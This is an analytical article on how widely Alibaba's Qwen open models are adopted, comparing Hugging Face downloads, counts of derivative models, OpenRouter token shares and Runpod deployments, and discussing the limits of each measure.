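The older Qwen2.5 generation still has slightly more downloads than Qwen3. Twelve Qwen2.5 models have 693 million downloads in total, and thirteen Qwen3 models have 590 million. After Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct, the most downloaded Qwen models are Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with 175 million and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 133.8 million. Both date from September 2024.

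Across all the models they track, Lambert and Brand give Qwen 44 per cent of downloads below 10 billion parameters and DeepSeek 47 per cent above 250 billion. The Qwen figure doesn't quite fit their family totals, in which Qwen's 942.1 million downloads by the end of February were 46 per cent of the 2.04 billion total. For Qwen to have 46 per cent overall, its share would have to be higher among large models than among small ones, but the May list shows the opposite. The 44 and 46 per cent figures probably come from different counts, so the 44 per cent is best treated as approximate.

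Lambert and Brand also write that Qwen has a significant lead in every size class except the very largest, but their own list suggests that it lacks one in some smaller classes too. Between 50 and 100 billion parameters, Llama has 47.9 million downloads on the list to Qwen's 28.1 million. In the next class up, gpt-oss-120b has more than twice as many downloads as the four Qwen models combined. Qwen models outside the top ten could narrow these gaps, but it would take a lot of them.

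### The small Qwen3 models and one vision model

In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, had 32.9 million downloads, including those of their quantized versions. This was slightly more than the 32.8 million for all the tracked models from Z.ai, MiniMax, Mistral, Moonshot, Nvidia and OpenAI combined.

Lambert and Brand say the smaller models drive Qwen's lead. That is probably right for small models in general, but these six made up only 21 per cent of Qwen's downloads that month. Without them, Qwen would still have had 120.7 million downloads, against 71.2 million for its eight main rivals combined. The six rivals in this comparison had also been catching up. In December, five small Qwen3 models beat them, but in February six models only matched them.

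Much of the rest must come from Qwen2.5 and the vision-language models. The seven VL models on the May list have 395 million downloads, or 30 per cent of the 27 models' total, and Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct accounts for more than half of those downloads. Qwen uploaded that model in October 2025, so it averaged almost a million downloads a day for seven months, close to the combined February rate of the six small Qwen3 models.

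The model has practical uses. A user who republished it as *Qwen3 VL 2B Instruct* chose it to extract text, tables and form fields from documents, and described it as "small enough to serve cheaply at volume". Qualcomm's *Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct* is a version for devices with its chips. But these uses don't explain why the model has so many more downloads than the larger Qwen3-VL models. Neither Qwen3-VL-4B nor Qwen3-VL-8B made the top ten in its class, so the 2B model has more than five times as many downloads as the 4B model.

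Few of those downloads seem to come from people who run the model at home. Ollama, a popular program for doing so, offers a quantized version of only 1.9 gigabytes. About five months after release, its page for Qwen3-VL showed 2.8 million downloads across all sizes. Ollama counts downloads differently from Hugging Face, and some home users run other programs, but a gap this large points to automated use of the Hugging Face repository. The public count doesn't separate real work from software testing.

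### Comparing models of different sizes and ages

Raw totals favour small models and old ones. Lambert and Brand note that a model with 1.5 billion parameters routinely gets 10 to 50 times as many downloads as one with 400 billion. They devised the Relative Adoption Metric (RAM) to compare a model with others of similar size at the same age:

RAM(*m*, *t*) = *D*(*m*, *t*) / *C*₁₀(*b*, *t*)

Here *D*(*m*, *t*) is the number of downloads model *m* had *t* days after its release, and *C*₁₀(*b*, *t*) is the number the tenth-ranked model in its size class, *b*, had at the same age. A score above 1 means model *m* had more downloads than the tenth-ranked model at that age.

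Qwen3.5-4B had about 166,000 downloads seven days after release. The tenth-ranked model between 1 and 5 billion parameters had about 24,000 at the same age, so Qwen3.5-4B's score, the ratio of the two, was roughly 7. The score was 8.9 after two weeks and 4.1 after 60 days.

Lambert and Brand take the 20 most downloaded models in the class and rank them again at each of seven ages from 7 to 365 days, so a different model can be tenth each time. They chose the tenth place over the average because one extremely popular model, such as Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct, would pull the average far above the downloads of a typical successful model.

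The scores after 60 days show how much this changes the picture. The figures for the tenth-ranked model follow from dividing each model's downloads by its score:

| Model | Size class | Downloads after 60 days | Tenth-ranked model | RAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1–5B | 6.3 million | 1.5 million | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek OCR | 1–5B | 9.4 million | 1.5 million | 6.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 10–50B | 12.7 million | 1.5 million | 8.8 |
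| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 100–250B | 3.2 million | 0.5 million | 6.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100–250B | 6.5 million | 0.5 million | 13.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Over 250B | 4.2 million | 0.7 million | 5.7 |

Qwen3.5-4B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had almost the same number of downloads at this age, but the OpenAI model scored more than three times as high because large models usually get fewer downloads. gpt-oss-120b was still doing well after 180 days, with 21.5 million downloads and a score of about 20. By this measure it is a bigger success than any Qwen3.5 model in the comparison. Qwen's strength is that its new models do well in several size classes at once.

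One weakness of the metric is that a model's score depends on the competition in its size class. Part of gpt-oss-120b's score comes from weak competition. If it had slightly more than 250 billion parameters, the limit for its class, the same number of downloads would give it a 60-day score of about 9. Qwen3.5-4B has the opposite problem, since seven of the ten most downloaded models in its class are also Qwen models, so Alibaba's past success raises the standard for its new releases.

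The metric also doesn't remove noise from the download counts. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.59 after 90 days, with 648,000 downloads, and Lambert and Brand list it among the models that underperformed. Yet it has 16 million downloads in the May list. Either many people adopted it late or automated traffic increased sharply, and the early scores didn't indicate that this would happen.

### Why developers choose Qwen

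Download counts don't show why people chose a model, so explanations for Qwen's lead have to be tested indirectly. Interconnects considers quality the main reason, because Chinese models had been the best open models on most benchmarks for over a year. It treats licences, model sizes, documentation and contact with developers as secondary reasons.

Quality doesn't predict which Qwen models people download, though it probably helps the family's reputation. In Alibaba's own tests, Qwen3-1.7B beats Qwen3-0.6B on nearly everything. When the models answered one set of mathematics problems without written reasoning, Qwen3-1.7B scored 73.0 and Qwen3-0.6B scored 55.2. Yet Qwen3-0.6B has 108 million downloads, while Qwen3-1.7B has 39.4 million. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct also scored far below Qwen3-1.7B, with 55.0, but has more than four times as many downloads. Its seven-month head start can't account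 for the whole difference.

Qwen is also not always the better choice against a rival of similar size. Google's Gemma-3-1B scored 46.4 on the same mathematics problems, lower than Qwen3-0.6B, but it scored 52.8 in creative writing, compared with 28.4 for Qwen3-0.6B. Gemma-3-1B has about a third as many downloads as Qwen3-0.6B.

Qwen's range of model sizes explains the pattern better. Qwen is the only family with a top-ten model in each of the seven size classes. DeepSeek's best-known models are all very large, and OpenAI's two open models start at 20 billion parameters, so neither company competes for the small-model downloads that dominate the totals. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports that models of all kinds with fewer than 1 billion parameters account for 83 per cent of the Hub's lifetime downloads.

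A wide range of models also suits researchers. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026), a study of distillation, used Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 as the teacher and the 1.7B and 4B models as students. Comparing two models token by token is much easier when they divide text into the same tokens, as these do. Such experiments also keep older models in use. *Weaken to Strengthen* (2026) used Qwen3-4B alongside Qwen3.5-4B in October 2026, when Qwen3-4B was 18 months old.

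The evidence that permissive licences increase downloads is mixed. Apache 2.0 removes a legal obstacle for companies, and Qwen is easier to fetch automatically than Llama because it requires no login. But Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct has 89.4 million downloads, the third-highest total in its size class, despite its non-commercial licence. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct leads its class even though it has Meta's own licence and access requirements. A permissive licence may affect what companies build more than it affects download counts.

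Multilingual ability is a weaker explanation for the lead in 2025. Qwen2.5, which supports 29 languages, produced much of that lead, and Qwen3 was the first to support 119. The Qwen team found that Qwen3 scored about the same as Gemma models of similar size on a reading test covering 80 languages, yet those Gemma models have far fewer downloads. The smallest models also gain less from the longer list of languages. In the Spanish tests with reasoning switched on, Qwen3-0.6B averaged 35.4, compared with 78.4 for the largest Qwen3 model.

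Frequent releases bring Qwen attention, and the strong starts of several Qwen3.5 models show that developers try new versions quickly. But launches can't explain all of the downloads, since more than half of those on the May list went to Qwen2.5. Once a developer's software depends on a model, replacing it takes work, and a new version may behave differently. Hugging Face's summer report, as quoted by Constellation Research, also found steady growth in derivatives, with 180 to 210 new ones a day through July 2026, and concluded that individual launches weren't the only cause.

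That leaves automated testing, which could produce a large part of the small-model downloads without anyone having chosen Qwen for its answers. If tests mostly use the smallest model of each design, that model should have the most downloads, as it does in Qwen3, Qwen3-VL and Qwen2.5-VL. But in Qwen2.5, the 1.5B chat model has four times as many downloads as the 0.5B one. The smallest model also needs the least computing power, so people may choose it for real work, and the pattern alone doesn't prove that tests cause the downloads.

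A stricter check excludes all models below 5 billion parameters, since tests are most likely to use small models. This reduces Qwen's total on the May list from 1,317 million to 450 million, and Llama's from 537 million to 374 million. Qwen's total drops from about 2.5 times Llama's to 1.2 times, so small models account for most of its lead but not all of it. The check also excludes all genuine use of the small models.

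## Models built on Qwen

Software tests can inflate download counts, so derivatives are a useful check, because somebody has to make and upload each one. Hugging Face and the ATOM Report also rank Qwen first by number of derivatives. But the published totals for 2026 range from 113,000 to more than 300,000, mainly because people count derivatives by different rules.

### How to count a derivative

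Most counts start from the base_model label, which applies to models that took very different amounts of work to make. Fine-tunes and adapters need new training. A merge only combines existing weights, for example by averaging them, and a format conversion rewrites the same weights for other software.

A merge has two or more parents, so a merge of a Qwen model and a Llama model can count toward both families' totals. According to Hugging Face's documentation, uploaders can also add any other tag, and the Hub adds some automatically. A model can therefore have a Qwen tag without naming a Qwen model as its parent.

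Derivatives can also have derivatives. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced family trees across 1.86 million models on the Hub. One IBM model had 146 descendants, about eight times the 18 made directly from it (five fine-tunes and 13 quantized versions). Long chains matter less for downloads, since Longpre and colleagues found that models at least two steps from an original had 7 per cent of the Hub's downloads.

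The following invented example applies three rules to seven uploads that all go back to Qwen3-0.6B. The last column uses the ATOM Report's filter. The report counts a derivative only if it has more than five lifetime downloads and its parent is on the report's list of tracked models, and it leaves out conversions to GGUF and similar formats.

| Invented upload | Parent on the label | Downloads | Direct derivatives | Whole tree | ATOM filter |
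|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune | Qwen3-0.6B | 40 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adapter | Qwen3-0.6B | 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| GGUF conversion | Qwen3-0.6B | 50,000 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Exact copy | Qwen3-0.6B | 900 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tune of the exact copy | The copy | 200 | No | Yes | No |
| Merge of the fine-tune with a Llama model | The fine-tune and Llama | 20 | No | Yes | No |
| Fine-tune tagged "qwen" | None | 60 | No | No | No |
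| Total for Qwen | | | 4 | 6 | 2 |

A count of everything tagged Qwen could include all seven. The ATOM filter keeps the exact copy, which contains nothing new, and drops a real fine-tune because its maker started from that copy. It would also count the merge as Meta's alone, because only the Llama parent is on the list.

### From 113,000 to more than 300,000

| Date in 2026 | Total | Source | What it includes |
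|---|---|---|---|
| January | More than 180,000 | Qwen team, in Xinhua | Not stated |
| March | More than 113,000 | Hugging Face | Derivatives of Qwen models on the Hub |
| March | More than 200,000 | Hugging Face | Every model on the Hub tagged Qwen |
| August | 151,448 | Hugging Face, in Constellation Research | Qwen-based derivatives on the Hub |
| August | More than 300,000 | Alibaba, in Fortune | The Qwen "ecosystem"; platforms not stated |
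| November | More than 170,000 | Hugging Face, in 凤凰网 | Models built on Qwen |

Hugging Face's three narrower totals are consistent with one another, so it probably used the same counting rule each time. The 113,000 figure appeared before the March report, in *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*, an article with a screenshot from 2 February. To get from 113,000 on that date to 151,448 by the end of July, the total would have had to grow by about 215 derivatives a day, slightly more than the 180 to 210 that Hugging Face reported for those months. At 180 a day from then on, it would have reached about 173,000 by the end of November, which agrees with Hugging Face's "more than 170,000".

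Alibaba's totals don't form such a series. To go from 180,000 in January to 300,000 in mid-August, Qwen would have needed about 560 new derivatives a day, almost three times the rate on the Hub. The Next Web treated the gap between Alibaba's 300,000 and Hugging Face's 151,448 as another case of Alibaba claiming more than the platform recorded, but different counting rules are at least as likely an explanation. In early 2026 the Hub had about 1.8 models tagged Qwen for every derivative in the narrower count. If that ratio still held in August, about 268,000 models had a Qwen tag, and derivatives on ModelScope could make up the rest of the 300,000.

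January's figure of 180,000 was probably a broad count too. It is far above the 113,000 derivatives that Hugging Face reported within three weeks of it, and fairly close to the 200,000 tagged models. Alibaba hasn't published how it counted either number, so 151,448 is the better figure for August.

Even that figure may be too low, because Hugging Face seems to credit each derivative to the account that published its immediate parent. It listed Unsloth, whose models are mostly copies and conversions of other developers' models, as the third-largest source of derivatives, after Qwen and Google. Unsloth would hardly appear in the ranking if Hugging Face had traced every derivative back to the original developer. A fine-tune of Unsloth's copy of a Qwen model therefore seems to add to Unsloth's total. Assuming that Meta was in the same ranking, Unsloth had between 58,000 and 82,000 derivatives.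 If half of them went back to Qwen, Qwen's total in August would have been between 180,000 and 193,000.

Google's models had 82,506 derivatives in August. Hugging Face put Qwen's total at 2.6 times that of all Meta's models and 4.7 times that of Llama, which implies about 58,000 for Meta and about 32,000 for Llama. In March, Hugging Face had written that Alibaba had more derivatives than Google and Meta combined. Alibaba still led their combined total in August, but only by roughly 10,000.

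### Qwen's share of new derivatives

The totals include everything uploaded since 2023, so they change slowly. Lambert and Brand track the share of each month's new derivatives instead. Qwen's share rose from 1 per cent in January 2024 to 69 per cent in February 2026. Meta's peaked at 44 per cent in August 2024 and had fallen to 11 per cent by February 2026.

These shares cover only a small part of the Hub. The number of public models grew from 2.43 million to 2.96 million in the first seven months of 2026, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国"抄作业"*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. That is about 2,500 new models a day, of which Qwen's 180 to 210 daily derivatives made up only about 8 per cent. Most of the others have no stated parent or come from models outside Lambert and Brand's list, such as image generators. The 69 per cent is the right figure for the choice between language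 models, but not for Qwen's share of all new models on the Hub.

The February figure may also be unusually high because Alibaba released Qwen3.5 that month. Lambert and Brand describe May 2025 to March 2026 as an equilibrium in which Qwen had at least 40 per cent of new derivatives and its share grew slowly. Meta and Google each kept about 10 per cent, although neither released many models.

The date when Qwen took the lead is less certain. The ATOM Report says that Qwen became the main choice as a base model "as early as June 2024", but it attributes that month's spike mostly to spam that got through the filter, whose threshold of five downloads is low enough for bots to reach. Lambert and Brand write that Meta had its strongest lead in derivatives in the second half of 2024, which rules out a lasting Qwen lead from June. They see the release of Qwen2.5 that September as the turning point.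 Qwen must therefore have moved ahead for good between late 2024 and May 2025, several months before it passed Llama in total downloads. The total changed later because Qwen first had to make up Llama's earlier lead, while a monthly share shows a change in developers' choices at once.

A large share can also fall quickly. Mistral had 57 per cent of new derivatives in December 2023, when there were few good small models to build on. By February 2026, all European developers together, including Mistral, had 4 per cent.

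### Who makes them

华尔街见闻 reported that the ten biggest model families have few official GGUF versions, but that other users have made many unofficial ones. People downloaded Qwen models in this format about 39.6 million times a month, nearly twice as often as Google's Gemma models and more than five times as often as Llama. The Hub counts every GGUF file separately, which raises the download counts for all three families.

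Conversions can also increase the number of derivatives without any new training. In the first seven months of 2026, the number of repositories that declared the GGUF format rose by 464 per cent, while the total number of model repositories rose by 21.5 per cent. Lambert and Brand exclude conversions for this reason, but their count therefore omits the versions that many people run at home.

Chip companies are another large group. Nvidia and AMD each published more than 200 new model repositories in those seven months, more than any other company. They optimized many of these models for their own chips. Most of the American open models with over 100 billion parameters were fine-tunes, quantized versions, conversions or hardware adaptations of Chinese models. 华尔街见闻 doesn't report how many were based on Qwen. Qwen's share may be modest, because other Chinese developers, above all DeepSeek,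 are stronger at the largest sizes.

Some programs produce derivatives in bulk. Gensyn, a company that runs a network for training models on many people's computers, keeps an unmodified copy of a small Qwen model on the Hub. The model card, Gensyn's *Qwen2.5 0.5B Instruct*, says that participants in its "RL Swarm" fine-tune the model on their own machines through peer-to-peer reinforcement learning. The Hugging Face user kevinbrown321 uploaded at least six of the resulting models within two days. They have apparently machine-generated names, such as "peaceful_savage_clam" and "secretive_rapid_termite", and the listing showed two to four downloads for each. An unfiltered count gives each of them the same weight as a carefully made model. The ATOM filter would remove them unless they attracted more downloads later.

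### Three derivatives with millions of downloads

The best-known models built on Qwen come from DeepSeek. When it released R1, DeepSeek also published smaller models made by training Qwen and Llama models on answers generated by R1. This simple form of distillation gave the smaller models some of R1's ability to reason step by step, and people could run them on ordinary hardware. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, for example, has about a twentieth of R1's 671 billion parameters.

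According to Lambert and Brand, the distilled model had 24.7 million downloads by May 2026, almost as many as R1 (24.8 million). It also had more than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (22.2 million), Alibaba's own chat model of the same size and generation. DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter distilled version of Llama had 4.6 million.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory built InternVL, a family of vision-language models, by connecting its own vision encoder to existing language models and training the combination. InternVL3-78B uses Qwen2.5-72B, and InternVL3.5-241B-A28B uses Qwen3-235B-A22B (the other 6 billion parameters are the vision encoder). By May 2026 the two had 6.3 million and 4.1 million downloads, compared with 6.1 million and 4 million for Alibaba's own vision models based on the same two Qwen sizes.

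In each of these cases, an outside developer built a model from Qwen's weights that was about as popular as Alibaba's comparable model. These models' downloads count towards the totals for DeepSeek and the Shanghai laboratory. Crediting all three models to Qwen would add 35.1 million downloads to the 1,317 million for the 27 Qwen models on the same list, an increase of less than 3 per cent. The effect would be larger among models with 10 to 50 billion parameters, where Qwen's share of the top ten's downloads would rise from 40 to 49 per cent.

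### Are derivatives better evidence than downloads?

Derivatives are better evidence than downloads of which models developers prefer to build on. An automated test can download a model many times without adding a derivative. Someone who fine-tunes a model has usually chosen it from several candidates and spent some time and computing power on it.

The two measures also agree closely when they cover the same period. In February 2026 Qwen had about six times as many new derivatives as Meta (69 per cent against 11) and about six times as many downloads as Llama's recent monthly average. Repeated requests inflate downloads and bulk uploads inflate derivatives, so the two errors are unlikely to favour Qwen by the same amount. The agreement is one of the stronger reasons to believe Qwen's lead over Llama is real. It is not complete proof, because small models are both the easiest to test with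 and the cheapest to fine-tune, and Qwen has more popular ones than Meta.

The number of derivatives is a much poorer measure of how many people use a model. Most models on the Hub have very few downloads, and a derivative that nobody runs adds as much to the total as DeepSeek's distilled model. An upload is also becoming weaker evidence that a person chose to build on a model. Clients that identify themselves as AI agents created about one in seven new repositories on Hugging Face in September 2026, 凤凰网 reported, though that figure includes datasets and apps as well as models.

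The measure also misses models that people use unchanged. Chinese models were the base for 70 per cent of new derivatives in February 2026, and Qwen alone for 69 per cent, which leaves about 1 per cent for DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and all other Chinese developers. Yet DeepSeek's models had 128.2 million downloads by the start of that year, more than Mistral's. Few people can afford to fine-tune DeepSeek's R1, which has 671 billion parameters, but they can run it unchanged or pay a company to run it. A version of Qwen that a business fine-tunes on its own documents is counted only if the business publishes it, and companies with confidential data have good reason not to.

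## Evidence of use beyond downloads

Chinese open-weight models lead American ones on measures of actual use, but Qwen's position depends on the measure. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, DeepSeek is far ahead of Qwen. On Runpod, a company that rents graphics processors to people who run their own models, Qwen is the most deployed language model. Neither company's data covers the home computers that run many of Qwen's small models.

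### OpenRouter's figures for January 2026

OpenRouter gives developers access to models from dozens of companies through one interface. It forwards each request to a provider that runs the chosen model, and it records the number of tokens in the request and the answer. The token count measures how much text a model has processed.

OpenRouter gave Lambert and Brand data on each month's ten most used open models. In the 14 months to January 2026, Chinese models' share of the top ten's tokens rose from 2.8 to 72.7 per cent. Meta's share fell from a peak of 37.4 per cent in January 2025 to zero by August.

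Most of China's gain went to companies other than Alibaba. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models had up to 75.6 per cent of the tokens in June 2025. In January 2026, DeepSeek still led with 31.1 per cent. Xiaomi was second with 27.2 per cent, although its MiMo-V2-Flash model had come out only the month before. Qwen and all other Chinese developers combined had 14.4 per cent, so Qwen had less than half of DeepSeek's share. A month earlier, Qwen had more downloads than eight rivals combined.

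The data may understate Qwen's use because they cover only the top ten models each month. A family whose traffic is spread over many models can have a large total without any of them making the list. For the same reason, Meta's zero means only that no Llama model made the top ten, and some developers may still have been using one.

### DeepSeek's lead in late 2026

OpenRouter's later rankings include closed models as well as open ones. They count each version of a model separately, so they too can hide a family with many versions. No Qwen model appears among the leaders in any of these three weeks:

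| Week in 2026 | Most used model | Its tokens | Upper limit for any one Qwen model |
|---|---|---|---|
| To 15 September | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna | 17.4 trillion | 2.43 trillion (tenth place) |
| 5 to 11 October | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 41 trillion | 8.28 trillion (fifth place) |
| To 7 December | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 77.8 trillion | 3.72 trillion (tenth place) |

The September figures come from OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026) and the December figures from its *LLM Rankings*. For October, *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026) names only the top five models, all Chinese, and the eighth.

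Figures in DoNews' *周Token消耗榜* for the week to 1 November show that Qwen, even counting its smaller models, had fewer tokens on OpenRouter than DeepSeek. OpenRouter processed 194 trillion tokens that week, and four DeepSeek models accounted for 69.6 trillion of them, or 36 per cent. Other Chinese models in the top 20 accounted for 46.9 trillion, of which at least 21.1 trillion went to one model from Z.ai and one from MiniMax. Models outside the top 20 accounted for 39 trillion. If Qwen had received all of those 39 trillion, plus every top-20 token not attributed to an American model or another Chinese developer, it would have had 64.7 trillion, still less than DeepSeek, and its real total must have been much lower.

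DeepSeek leads by number of text requests as well as by tokens. Mozilla found that it took first place in requests on 3 August, after Google had held it for 51 weeks. In August, eight of the ten most used models by tokens were open-weight, and seven of those eight were Chinese. According to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), Chinese models had led American ones for 30 consecutive weeks by 22 November, with DeepSeek models in first and second place for the last five.

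Qwen had been doing better in the spring. Codesota's *OpenRouter trends* (2026), a snapshot from April, listed it among the developers gaining share and showed Qwen3.6 Plus in use in 27 of 30 apps. The newest open model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, had 501 billion tokens in the ranking to 7 December, days after its release. That was about a seventh of the tenth-ranked model's total, though the other models' totals covered a full week.

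### What OpenRouter's token counts leave out

OpenRouter processed 250 trillion tokens in the last full week of November, but its *State of AI, 2026* (2026) acknowledges that this isn't the whole market. OpenRouter's rankings leave out requests that customers send directly to a developer's own service, so they miss Qwen use that Alibaba sells through its cloud business. eWeek's *Alibaba’s Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google* (2026) mentions business customers in Southeast Asia and Africa, whose use wouldn't appear in OpenRouter's rankings.

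OpenRouter's users are also unusual. In a 2025 study of 100 trillion tokens by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, roleplay made up 52 per cent of the use of open models and programming 15 to 20 per cent, according to a summary by Empirical Economics of AI. A company that sorts invoices or translates product descriptions may choose quite different models.

By late 2026, software agents produced most of the traffic. An agent resends its instructions, files and earlier results to a model at each step of a task, so it uses far more tokens than a person in a chat. In October the average request from an agent had 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 from a person. In November agents accounted for 79 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens but only 21 per cent of the answers that models generated. Automation therefore inflates token counts as well as download counts, though an agent's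 tokens do represent work that someone wanted done. Automation probably favours cheap models that programmers use for long tasks, such as DeepSeek's Flash series.

Prices and defaults can change the ranking quickly. Weekly token use of MiniMax M3.1 Flash fell by about 55 per cent when its free period ended, DoNews reported. Use of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 grew partly because DeepSeek kept the same access point as the previous version, so developers could switch without changing their code. Many of them may never have compared it with a Qwen model.

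The biggest gap in OpenRouter's data on Qwen is local use. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, an article on the Mozilla.ai blog, criticizes the 2025 study for reporting that small models were losing share. Models with fewer than 15 billion parameters can run on an ordinary processor or a consumer graphics card, and OpenRouter has no record of that use. The article gives no figures for local use and promotes a Mozilla.ai product that tracks it, but the criticism is sound. Most of Qwen's downloads are of models this small, so OpenRouter's data is least informative about the models that account for most of Qwen's download lead.

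### One cloud copy against thousands of laptops

A reader of Interconnects raised the main objection to ranking developers by downloads. The reader thought a developer's influence depended on how much its models were used, and that one copy of Moonshot's much larger K2 model on a cloud service could be used far more than thousands of copies of a small Qwen model that hobbyists try on their laptops.

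Lambert replied that downloads were imperfect but "still one of the best metrics we have", and that work on OpenRouter's data was under way.

A laptop owner who sends a small Qwen model 30 requests a day, each as long as the average human request on OpenRouter, would use about 105,000 tokens a day. Moonshot's newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, averaged 617 billion tokens a day on OpenRouter in the 30 days to 7 December, roughly what 5.9 million such laptops would process. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 averaged 10.9 trillion, roughly what more than 100 million would process.

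Qwen's official repositories averaged 292 million downloads a month in the first seven months of 2026. For Qwen to match Kimi's traffic, about one in 50 of a month's downloads would have to come from a regular laptop user, which is possible. To match DeepSeek's, it would have to be more than one in three, which is hard to believe when so many downloads are repeat requests from the same users and programs. The calculation leaves out people who still use a model they downloaded months ago, companies that run Qwen for their own customers, and all of Kimi's and DeepSeek's traffic outside OpenRouter. A lead in downloads therefore can't be read as a lead in total use.

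Lambert and Brand's later ATOM Report gives a fuller answer. It says that all the usage data they have are "strongly correlated" with Hugging Face downloads and show a similar distribution. The report doesn't include a correlation coefficient, but its figures allow a partial test.

The evidence supports the claim well at the level of countries. China passed the United States in both downloads and OpenRouter tokens in the summer of 2025. Chinese models accounted for 62 per cent of the downloads added to the ATOM series in the year to the end of February 2026, and 72.7 per cent of OpenRouter tokens in January 2026.

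For developers, it mostly fails:

| Developer | Downloads in the ATOM series | Share of listed OpenRouter tokens, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 942.1 million by the end of February 2026 | At most 14.4% |
| Meta (Llama) | 476.0 million by the end of February 2026 | None in the top ten since August 2025 |
| DeepSeek | 128.2 million by the start of January 2026 | 31.1% |
| Xiaomi | Not among the leading developers | 27.2% |

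The two families with the most downloads accounted for few or none of the tokens on the list, while Xiaomi accounted for over a quarter with hardly any downloads. Cumulative downloads favour older families such as Llama, but Llama was still gaining 25 million downloads a month when it had no model in OpenRouter's top ten. Lambert and Brand acknowledge that DeepSeek leads on OpenRouter and that use there is divided among more developers.

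China leads in both downloads and tokens, but this is partly a coincidence. It leads in downloads mainly because of Qwen, and in tokens because of DeepSeek and Xiaomi, a difference that country totals hide. The two measures agree better among very large models, where DeepSeek also leads in downloads. This suggests that model size causes much of the mismatch, since people tend to run small models themselves and pay a service to run large ones.

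### Self-hosted models on Runpod

The best evidence that Qwen leads in actual use comes from Runpod, whose customers load the weights of a model they choose onto rented graphics processors and run it themselves. This is the kind of use that a download should lead to. *The AI market looks nothing like the narrative* (Daniels, 2026) reported from Runpod's production logs that Qwen had overtaken Llama as the most deployed self-hosted language model on the platform, and that Llama 4 had "near-zero adoption". According to TFiR, Qwen overtook Llama 3.1, which is also the most downloaded Llama version on Hugging Face.

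Runpod says more than 500,000 developers and companies use its platform. It sells computing power, so it has no obvious reason to favour Alibaba. Its finding also matches the download ranking on Qwen's lead over Llama and the failure of Llama 4. However, Daniels gives no percentages, so Qwen's lead could be narrow. The article also doesn't explain whether a deployment that runs for five minutes counts as much as one that runs all year. Runpod and Hugging Face may also record some of the same events, because a rented machine often has to download the model's weights when it starts.

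### Surveys of developers, and the gap between tokens and money

Surveys can reach people whose use doesn't appear in any platform's logs. In a 2026 survey of developers by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 79 per cent used open models and 71 per cent used closed ones, with half using both. Open models also had slightly more uses per developer (5.1 against 4.6).

Open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, and developers most often named the cost of computing power as an obstacle. Mozilla attributes the difference to a lack of good tools for running open models. Some of Qwen's downloads must therefore come from projects that never reached customers. The published results don't separate Qwen from other open models, so they can't confirm or contradict its lead.

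Open models also earn much less than their share of use suggests. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) cites an earlier Mozilla finding that open models had 20 per cent of token usage and 4 per cent of revenue, but does not specify the market. On OpenRouter, the open-weight share of tokens was 31 per cent in December 2025 and reached 78 per cent in late November 2026. Mozilla's lower figure may cover a wider market, including closed developers' direct sales.

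In both sources, though, open models earned much less per token than closed ones, about a sixth as much by Mozilla's figures and about a tenth by OpenRouter's. Closed models still took nearly three-quarters of spending on OpenRouter in 2026. Even a clear lead in tokens would therefore be weak evidence of how much Qwen or any other open family earns.

### Popularity and quality

Unlike these measures, two indexes from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis rank models by quality. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses one of them, the Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led all open-weight models with a score of 337, although Qwen had the most downloads of any family. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, and the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude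 Fable 5.2, scored 368.

Artificial Analysis's other measure, the Intelligence Index, combines ten tests of skills such as office work, programming and scientific reasoning. Artificial Analysis's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives Kimi K3.1 Pro a score of 55. In October, Willison (2026) wrote in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58, and that no open-weight model had come so close to the best closed models before.

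Alibaba can make models of this standard too. In mid-September, Qwen3.8 Max scored 53.4 on the same index, level with Claude Fable 5.1 at the top of OpenRouter's list. Its weights were probably not public, because otherwise an open-weight model would already have been tied for first place a month before Willison called Kimi's result unprecedented. Alibaba also kept Qwen4-Max private. Its strongest models therefore seem to be unavailable for download, so they add nothing to the totals on Hugging Face.

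Token use doesn't follow quality closely either. Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked only seventh by tokens on OpenRouter in the 30 days to 7 December, when DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 processed almost 18 times as many. Codesota concluded in April that traffic followed price more than quality. At that time, Claude Opus 4.6 was first by spending but only about fourth by tokens. The order is different again for followers on Hugging Face, which reported that DeepSeek had the most of any organization in early 2026 and Qwen the fourth most.

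The overall quality ranking matters little to most people who download Qwen. Mozilla found in September that the best model that runs on a single graphics processor scored 23 points below the top of the Intelligence Index. Someone with a laptop has to choose among models that fit on it, and an index of the strongest models can't show whether Qwen's small models are the best ones that fit.

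## What Alibaba gains from open models, and how investors responded

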